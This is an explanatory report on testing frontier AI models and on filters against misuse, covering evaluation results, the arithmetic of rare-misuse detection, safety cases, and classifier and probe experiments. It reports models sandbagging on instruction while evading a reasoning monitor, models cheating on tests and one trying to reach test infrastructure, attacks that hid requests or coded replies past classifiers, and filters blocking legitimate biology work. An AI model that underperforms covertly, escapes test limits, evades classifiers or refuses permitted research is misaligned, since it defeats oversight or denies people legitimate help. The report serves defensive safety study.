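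High scores can also come from memory. Astra got 100% on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI believes that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws, which shows that its ability didn't come only from remembering old ones.

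### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could adjust its behaviour to suit the tester. This weakens testers' assumption that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

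The most worrying adjustment would be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. To test whether Astra could do this, OpenAI told it to underperform, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

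Astra was following instructions here, so this result is not evidence that it held back in its real evaluations. Holding back would matter most where a low score is the reason for leaving a safeguard off. Astra reached the highest danger level in cybersecurity anyway, but OpenAI's decision not to apply its Critical safeguards in biology relies on scores below the Critical threshold.

Models also take shortcuts that make a score hard to interpret. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes models searching the internet for solutions. During a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. A score overstates a model's skill at the intended task if the model found the solution online,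 but the attempted break-in suggests abilities that the task was never meant to measure.

Outside testers rarely have much time. When AISI tested Astra, it could not complete its agentic tests of how well monitors can follow the model's behaviour, and limited testing time made its analysis less thorough. SecureBio says that access varies between developers and that companies often decide what testers may examine. Companies are also not required to act on the testers' findings.

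### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Developers still have to decide which safeguards to switch on, even though the evidence is rarely conclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted before they had proof. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology "precautionarily" because it passed the three tests, and says that laboratory trials may eventually change that conclusion. Anthropic applied the same "cannot rule out" rule to Claude Opus 4, where it was concerned about the help the model might give people with a basic scientific education.

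The reasoning becomes clearer as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives real help towards a catastrophe, *H* the harm that would follow without safeguards, *r* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost, including the legitimate work they block. Safeguards are then worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

or, put differently, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *H*). Suppose the harm would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They would be worth having at any probability above 0.2%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the formula can't make the decision. It does explain why a company that waited for proof would be waiting far too long.

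Tests before release can seldom show that a model is very unlikely to succeed at a task. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts in about one in twenty such tests. An attacker can also make more than ten attempts.

In practice, Anthropic has ruled some dangers out. It says its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were clearly well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with its precautions for Opus 4, which concerned novices. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about sophisticated users for its current models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology. One objection to the rule is that no test can ever prove a model harmless, so the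 rule would end up requiring every safeguard for every model. This objection has more force now, because the people who lose access include working scientists, and caution does much more harm than it did when the filters covered only known weapons.

The rule also leaves a lot to each company's judgement. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to begin an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. CSIS argues that government agencies buying frontier models should require recurring evaluations, incident reports and audit logs, because tests before release cannot cover every scenario.

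Developers still need the early tests. Without them, a developer would have to put the same restrictions on every model or wait for someone to get hurt. Before any customer had access to Astra, OpenAI judged that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it tightened its internal controls and paused work that didn't comply. The tests also helped defenders, because Astra found browser and operating-system flaws that OpenAI promptly reported to the software's maintainers.

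## The arithmetic of finding rare misuse in heavy traffic

After releasing a model, a provider has to find a few dangerous exchanges among millions of ordinary ones. Its success depends on how often its filters make mistakes and on how rare the misuse is, though people tend to overlook the rarity.

A filter can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a harmful exchange (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag a harmless exchange (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

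Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall concerns only harmful exchanges and the false-positive rate only harmless ones, so neither changes when misuse becomes rarer. Precision does change, because it compares the two groups. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* exchanges, the filter correctly flags *N* × *b* × *R* and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F*. *N* cancels out, which leaves

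Precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When *b* is tiny, this is roughly *bR* / *F*. If misuse becomes half as common, precision falls by about half, even though the filter works as before.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. The provider uses a cascade, in which a first screen that is cheap to run checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second, more expensive screen. Both screens have 95% recall. The first wrongly flags 5% of the harmless exchanges it checks, and the second wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it.

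| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Passed on by the cheap screen | 9.5 | about 500,000 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the costly screen | about 9 | about 5,000 | 0.18% |

The cascade catches nine of the ten harmful exchanges, but fewer than one in 500 of its flags is genuine. Catching all ten would barely raise that share, to 10 of 5,010 flags, or 0.2%. To make half its flags genuine, the provider would have to cut the overall false-positive rate from 0.05% to about one in a million. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.9999% of this traffic correctly. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this problem for rare events in general.

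If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the same cascade would have a precision of about 15%, and at one in 100 it would reach 95%. Nobody knows the true rate for a live service, and test sets don't reveal it, because they need a much higher share of harmful cases than live traffic to have enough for measuring recall. The precision of 0.647 that OpenAI reported for its reasoning monitor therefore applies only to the mix of cases in its test.

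The share of a detector's alerts that are genuine also depends on which harmless cases it is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that scored well on a standard measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless activity. When 2% of cases were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were genuine. That figure rose to 11.7% when all the harmless cases were plainly benign, and fell to 3.9% when they were all easy to mistake for attacks.

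Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson doubted such a rate was attainable. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most detectors that don't rely on known attack signatures still had false-positive rates of around one in 100.

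### What the cascade costs

Suppose that the cheap screen uses 1% as much computing as generating a reply, and the costly one uses 50%. All the traffic goes through the cheap screen, but only 5% goes on to the costly one, so the total is

1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%

Running the costly screen on everything would cost 50%. The cascade costs less, but its recall can't be higher than the cheap screen's, because the costly screen never checks what the cheap one lets through. It therefore makes sense to set the cheap screen to flag even weak signs of misuse, since a false positive at that stage only leads to another check.

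*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system with similar proportions, which ran alongside live traffic for a month. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the second stage flagged a little under 1% of that, or 0.05% of all traffic. In an earlier version, the first stage used about 77% of the computation because it had to process all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe, a tiny classifier that uses activations the main model has already computed, helped cut the system's computation to about an eighth.

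That system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In cybersecurity, the example's assumed 1% false-flag rate may be too low, because exchanges that reach the second screen have already been flagged once as suspicious. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a probe that flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless security requests. If the second screen had that 6.7% rate, it would produce about 33,500 false flags in the example instead of 5,000.

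### Adding up evidence on an account

Serious misuse usually takes many exchanges, which gives the provider several chances to notice it. Suppose a filter has a 30% chance of catching each harmful exchange, and a user has ten of them. If each detection is independent of the others, the chance that the filter misses all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that it catches at least one is about 97%.

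False positives add up in the same way. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the chance that a harmless user gets through 1,000 exchanges without a flag is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The filter will flag the other 39% at least once. A provider that banned people at the first flag would lose more than a third of these heavy users, so it might wait for more flags.

| Flags needed to act | Misusers caught within 10 harmful exchanges | Harmless users caught within 1,000 exchanges |
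|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 85% | 9% |
| 3 | 62% | 1.4% |

Even with a threshold of three flags, 1.4% of a million such users is about 14,000 people, and there may be only a few misusers among them. A reviewer can narrow the list by checking how dangerous the flagged exchanges were and what share of the account's activity they make up. Three flags in ten exchanges are much more worrying than three in a thousand, although a misuser can lower that share by adding harmless traffic.

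These calculations treat every exchange as independent, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak that gets past the filter will use it again. In the worst case, all ten attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance of catching the person stays at 30%.

An attacker can also spread the work over ten accounts so that there is little evidence of misuse in any one of them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that adds up weak signals from related activity across accounts. It did better than a monitor that judged each conversation alone, but its advantage narrowed when the ratio of harmless to harmful conversations rose from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. In the invented example, the ratio is a million to 1.

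False positives aren't independent either, because they cluster on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Suppose the average of 0.05% came entirely from 1% of users, with the filter flagging 5% of their exchanges. After 1,000 exchanges each, those users would have about 50 flags apiece and the other 99% would have none. Waiting for three flags, or even twenty, before acting would not protect a security researcher in that 1%. For these users, a long record of flags is weak evidence of misuse, and the provider needs to know who they are and what they do.

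### Setting the threshold

Many filters produce a score, and the provider decides how high it must be before something happens. The right threshold depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is genuine, *B* the harm that the response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of responding by mistake. Responding is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At the cascade's precision of 0.18%, *B* has to be at least about 550 times *C* to justify blocking. Blocking a reply by mistake may lose a user an hour's work, which is a small harm compared with the benefit of stopping a real step towards a biological weapon. Blocking therefore passes the test easily in that case, even though nearly every block is wrong. It probably fails the test for a crude phishing email.

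Logging can have a much lower threshold, since a mistaken log entry means only some extra storage and some loss of privacy. Human review takes more time. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 5,009 flags, they would need about 417 hours, or a full day's work from 52 people. Almost all the flags would be false alarms, and Axelsson expected a security officer who faced mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. He also noted the old advice that burglars should defeat an alarm system in the daytime, when guards are used to it going off. A provider may therefore block many exchanges automatically and send only the highest-scoring ones to reviewers.

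A mistaken ban can cut someone off from work they depend on, so a ban needs the strongest evidence, and it makes sense to require several serious flags and a human decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for a similar problem in network security, where responding to every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting is riskier when a single reply could do great harm, but the provider can block that reply at once and decide about the account later.

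To set this trade-off, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the share of missed attacks a weight of 5. They had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1, which let too many through. With the higher weight, the type of probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attack prompts instead of 16.7%, while its false flags on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones, one missed attack in the invented traffic would count as much as 100,000 false flags, even though the false-positive weight is ten times larger.

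### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Even a provider that knows all these error rates may not know whether its model is safe enough to release. It can try to answer that question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates safety cases based on a model's inability to do harm from those based on safeguards.

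*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case based on safeguards, for a hypothetical developer worried about misuse by novices. It measures safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester needs for each additional answer. Because bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, the developer lets testers continue and adds time to their totals for each ban they would have received. The added time is based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account.

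The developer then estimates the yearly harm with and without the model:

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the extra time measured by the red team. After *r* requests, the attacker has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but making those requests takes longer, and some people will have given up by then.

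Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year make an attempt, and that anyone who persists long enough has a 1% chance of success. An attempt takes 60 days with an unprotected model, and half of them persist that long. With safeguards it takes 110 days, and one in ten persists. Without any model it takes 200 days, and one in fifty persists. The expected number of successes per year is then 0.05 with the unprotected model, 0.01 with the safeguards and 0.002 with no model. The protected model therefore adds 0.008 successes a year compared with no model. The developer multiplies this by *D* and compares the result with the highest risk it is willing to accept.

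Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks. The developer in the example commits to fixing its safeguards or restricting access within one month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts.

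### How well the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model, "some of which are false", and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Some of the assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. This is plausible for a biological weapon but not for a cyberattack, and they acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet cover threats that develop so quickly.

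The simulation also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number stays fixed, even after someone releases a universal jailbreak. But a public jailbreak would help many people at once and might tempt some who would not otherwise have tried, so the simulation is least reliable in the situation it is meant to examine.

Another assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If it also made a successful attack more destructive, *D* would rise and the estimate would be too low. Attackers in the risk model also send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and gain nothing from sending more than a fixed number per day. A real attacker would look for questions that the filters let through, and an agent could carry out many steps from a single instruction.

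The red team's results are only useful if its members are at least as good at evading safeguards as the people the developer is worried about. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000, so skilled testers should usually be at least as good as them. But a novice can also use a jailbreak that someone more skilled has published. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier version of their cascade, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Once such a jailbreak is public, *E*(*r*) may shrink to the time it takes to copy it.

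Nobody can measure the number of misuse attempts or the damage from a successful one with any confidence. Clymer and colleagues call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies with false alarms. The three months in their simulation are uncertain for the same reason. They begin when the jailbreak appears, which may be long before the developer learns of it. If fixing the safeguards takes a month, the developer has about two months to notice. A jailbreak that is kept private won't appear on a public forum, so the developer would have to find it in its own traffic.

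## Experiments on classifiers that block single exchanges

The time safeguards add to an attack depends on how often a classifier stops someone trying to get past it. Researchers measure this in controlled experiments by counting how many attacks succeed with and without the classifier. They also run the classifier on ordinary traffic to see how much harmless work it would block. Anthropic has published detailed results of this kind for a design it calls a constitutional classifier.

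### How Anthropic builds a constitutional classifier

A classifier learns from examples, but a provider has few real examples of people seeking help with weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) solved this by having language models write the examples. The models work from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. The permitted categories are needed to teach the classifier not to flag everything that mentions chemistry.

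The researchers then build the training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms.
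3. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless material, collected from contractors, to keep false positives down.

They use this data to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier labels the user's whole prompt. The output classifier scores the reply as the main model writes it, because users expect text to appear immediately. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

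Training the output classifier is tricky because each label describes a whole reply, while the classifier has to score unfinished ones. Let *s* be its estimate at the current token and *m* the highest estimate so far in that reply. Sharma and colleagues train it on the mixture

(1 − ω) × *s* + ω × *m*

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, every token contributes to the learning, which keeps it stable. Later the maximum takes over, because it matches how the classifier works in use. Once the system has stopped a reply, a lower score on the next token would make no difference.

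A developer can adapt this method to a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real cases to accumulate.

### What the first version achieved

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported on two systems. The first was a prototype tested in a bounty programme with prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

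The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on synthetic jailbreaks, after discarding any that failed against a model without refusal training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adding the classifiers to refusal training reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. It made more mistakes on harmless chemistry questions than on other traffic.

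The prototype that people had attacked for thousands of hours was unusable, and the usable system had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against its first generation of classifiers.

The bounty programme also showed how hard it is to grade a jailbreak. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unprotected model would have covered. Some participants earned high scores with very long answers that happened to mention many of the points, so those answers may have been of little use to an attacker. In another case, a report that seemed to show a universal jailbreak depended on a software fault, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

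Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection could greatly reduce the danger of a process with many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps, and partial answers were useless, the chance of completing them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker could find some of the missing answers elsewhere.

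### Judging the request and the reply together

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two groups of attacks that got past the first generation of classifiers. Some hid the request from the input classifier, and others disguised the reply so that it looked harmless on its own. These attacks also make the main model less accurate, so the attacker gets worse answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but it answered only 49% correctly under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

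Anthropic's next design used an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that produced it. A coded reply is easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the request that set up the code. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the two separate classifiers, so Anthropic moved to a cascade, and later to a cascade that starts with a probe.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious breaks found | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
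|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier needs. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

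The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 experiment. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%. The drop from that figure is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The 0.05% is also a share of all traffic, so it doesn't measure how often chemists and biologists are refused.

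### How the probe computes its score

As the main model writes each token, it computes a large set of activations in each of its layers. The probe gives every activation a weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x* values are the activations, the *w* values are weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant. This is called a linear probe because it only multiplies and adds. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

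One odd token can produce a high score by accident. To keep this from blocking a harmless reply, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In deployment, they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

The researchers also change how much each token counts in training. A dangerous reply may open with several harmless sentences, but every token in it is labelled harmful. If all tokens counted equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. The researchers therefore weight each token by e raised to the power of its averaged score. Tokens with low scores count very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply is penalized heavily. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and the two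 worked best together. With both, and with activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Reusing the main model's activations saves a lot of computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

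When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, a probability of about 44%. If the provider blocks at 50%, the reply continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it. With a classifier score of −1, the final score would be 0.65, or about 66%, so the system would block the reply.

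Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Their scores on the 7,000 exchanges agreed less closely than those of two text-based classifiers. The probe, for example, flagged more harmless scientific requests when used alone.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its text. The fixed set of attacks can't show whether this is true, because nobody could adapt them to the probe. A new bounty programme, in which participants attacked the finished system, was a better test.

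### What counts as breaking the system

In that programme, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", which took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues define such a vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions, with each answer covering at least half of what an unprotected model's answer would. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which had to do this for all eight questions.

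This definition suits the threat of a novice who needs help at every step, but not that of someone stuck on one step, for whom a single answer might be enough. An attack that answers five questions doesn't count, and neither does a set of different attacks that together answer all eight. The grading measures how much of the expected content an answer covers, which is only a rough guide to whether a novice could use it. The questions concerned only weapons of mass destruction, so the results provide little evidence about cybersecurity, or about harmful work that someone splits across many innocent-looking conversations.

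The rate of breaks is also very uncertain because it is based on one success in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of succeeding, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the first version's rate of 0.0187. The researchers had also changed some of the questions and the prizes since testing the first version. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic made its system much cheaper to run without badly weakening it, but not that the system became several times harder to break. Universal jailbreaks may also exist even if a bounty programme finds none, since outside experts found some for the earlier cascade.

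### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues tried probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to tell from legitimate work. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and classified only the user's input.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request can take up a tiny part of one. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so harmless text dilutes the signal. For example, a harmful request of ten tokens that each score 5 has an average of 5 on its own. Adding 1,000 harmless tokens that score −1 each lowers the average to about −0.94, so the probe would miss the request.

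Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The harmful request then gets the same score however much harmless text surrounds it. The table compares this "rolling" probe with simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers instructed to judge the prompt itself. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily in its average.

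| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Gradually escalating attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

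Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts, because they have many more chances to produce a high score by accident. One design that relied on single tokens instead of short stretches flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Long prompts are one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use. Kramár and colleagues included such shifts in all their tests, and no detector did best on every one. The rolling probe handled long prompts well but missed about a quarter of the conversations that began innocently and turned malicious, and over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini missed fewer of both but flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, about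 twice the probe's rate. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Pairing a probe with a language model gave better results. The combined system allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of the prompts, the combined system had a lower overall error than either part alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. However, the error bars are wide, and the differences between the best combinations could be due to chance.

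In Anthropic's cascade, the second classifier checks everything the probe flags, including the most obvious cases. Google's arrangement runs the more compute-intensive check only on prompts where it is most likely to change the outcome. This uses compute efficiently, but a harmless prompt with a very high probe score gets no second check.

Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The researchers also had an automated system write and test about 2,500 probe designs, and the best performed about as well as the rolling probe. Finding a good design may therefore become easier than collecting realistic data to test it on.

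### Filters for biology

Outside researchers usually can't separate a large provider's classifiers from its other safeguards, but they can study guard models, which are ready-made classifiers that a developer can place in front of a language model.

General guard models may lack the knowledge to judge biological requests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models on requests to design toxin-like proteins, and 20 of them refused fewer than 5% of the requests. Other software then predicted whether each resulting sequence resembled a real protein and whether it was likely to be toxic. Up to 50.7% of a model's responses passed this screen, though nobody made or tested the proteins. A filter that judges only the wording would struggle to find such replies, since the best language model tested as a judge recognised just 17.5% of the sequences that had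 passed the screen.

The researchers therefore built BioSafe-Guard, which filters the request instead of the reply. They took a small language model already trained on biomedical literature and trained it further on only 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts about protein design. They then tested it on 631 harmful prompts that were not in its training data.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked, tested with Gemini 3 Flash | Harmless protein requests blocked |
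|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| Similar model without biomedical training | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (general) | 85.1% | 11.3% |
| ShieldGemma (general) | 28.2% | 9.3% |

These figures include requests that the general filters let through but Gemini itself refused. With BioSafe-Guard, at most 0.5% of any model's responses could pass the toxicity screen.

The filter without biomedical training did almost as well in this table, but it blocked so many harmless questions on a biology exam that Gemini's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, the score was 93.2%. A small training set can therefore be enough if the underlying model has already been trained in the field. The results also show that a filter can have a low false-positive rate on one kind of harmless request and a very high one on another.

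BioSafe-Guard's results may overstate its performance for a similar reason. Its training and test prompts came from the same protein database, and the harmless ones concerned non-toxic proteins, so the results don't show how it would treat someone developing an antivenom, who has a good reason to ask about toxins. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as legitimate research, the share it missed rose from about 1% to 8.0%.

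In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a biology software company, tested six open guard models on 33 tasks with a concealed threat and 40 routine research tasks. Many of the threats were in the attached biological data, and the wording of the request could look ordinary.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but it also refused 55% of the legitimate tasks. A filter that flagged 55% of all tasks at random would have caught about 55% of the threats, so much of Llama Guard 4's apparent success came from refusing so often. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught only 9% of the threats. Shieldstral, a new guard model from Mistral, gave the legitimate tasks higher danger scores on average than the threats, so no threshold would separate the two well.

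The guards seemed to react to alarming names. Five of the six blocked a project on controlling malaria through mosquito genetics, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard's category for weapons of mass destruction flagged legitimate research 34 times and real threats only 3 times. Llama Guard caught most of the threats under its category for misuse of computer code, probably because the tasks contained scripts or data files. If so, it could easily miss the same threats in another format.

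The test was small, and LatchBio points out that most of these guards were not trained for detailed biological reasoning. The test also covered only classifiers that check the input, so it doesn't show how well a large provider's full set of safeguards works. Still, a company that put one of these guards in front of an open-weight model would get little protection against a skilled user, and the guard would often block its scientists' work.

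### General models or specialised filters?

One proposed solution is to replace specialised filters with a capable general model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared the two approaches. Its title refers to an observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. In January and February 2025, researchers from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, collected 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. They tested filters already on the market, then asked general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 whether each prompt was harmful.

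The general models did better than the specialised filters. Some specialised filters caught none of the direct questions about hacking or weapons of mass destruction, but flagged harmless questions written in the format of a known jailbreak. They had apparently learned to recognise jailbreak formats rather than dangerous requests. The researchers concluded that none of the five filters was good enough for high-stakes use.

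A general model doesn't always act on its own judgement of whether a prompt is harmful. It may answer a question that it classifies as harmful, or refuse one that it classifies as harmless. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports such conflicts on about 30% of the prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 50% for Mistral Large. This is a reason to run the misuse check as a separate step, even when the same model also answers the prompt.

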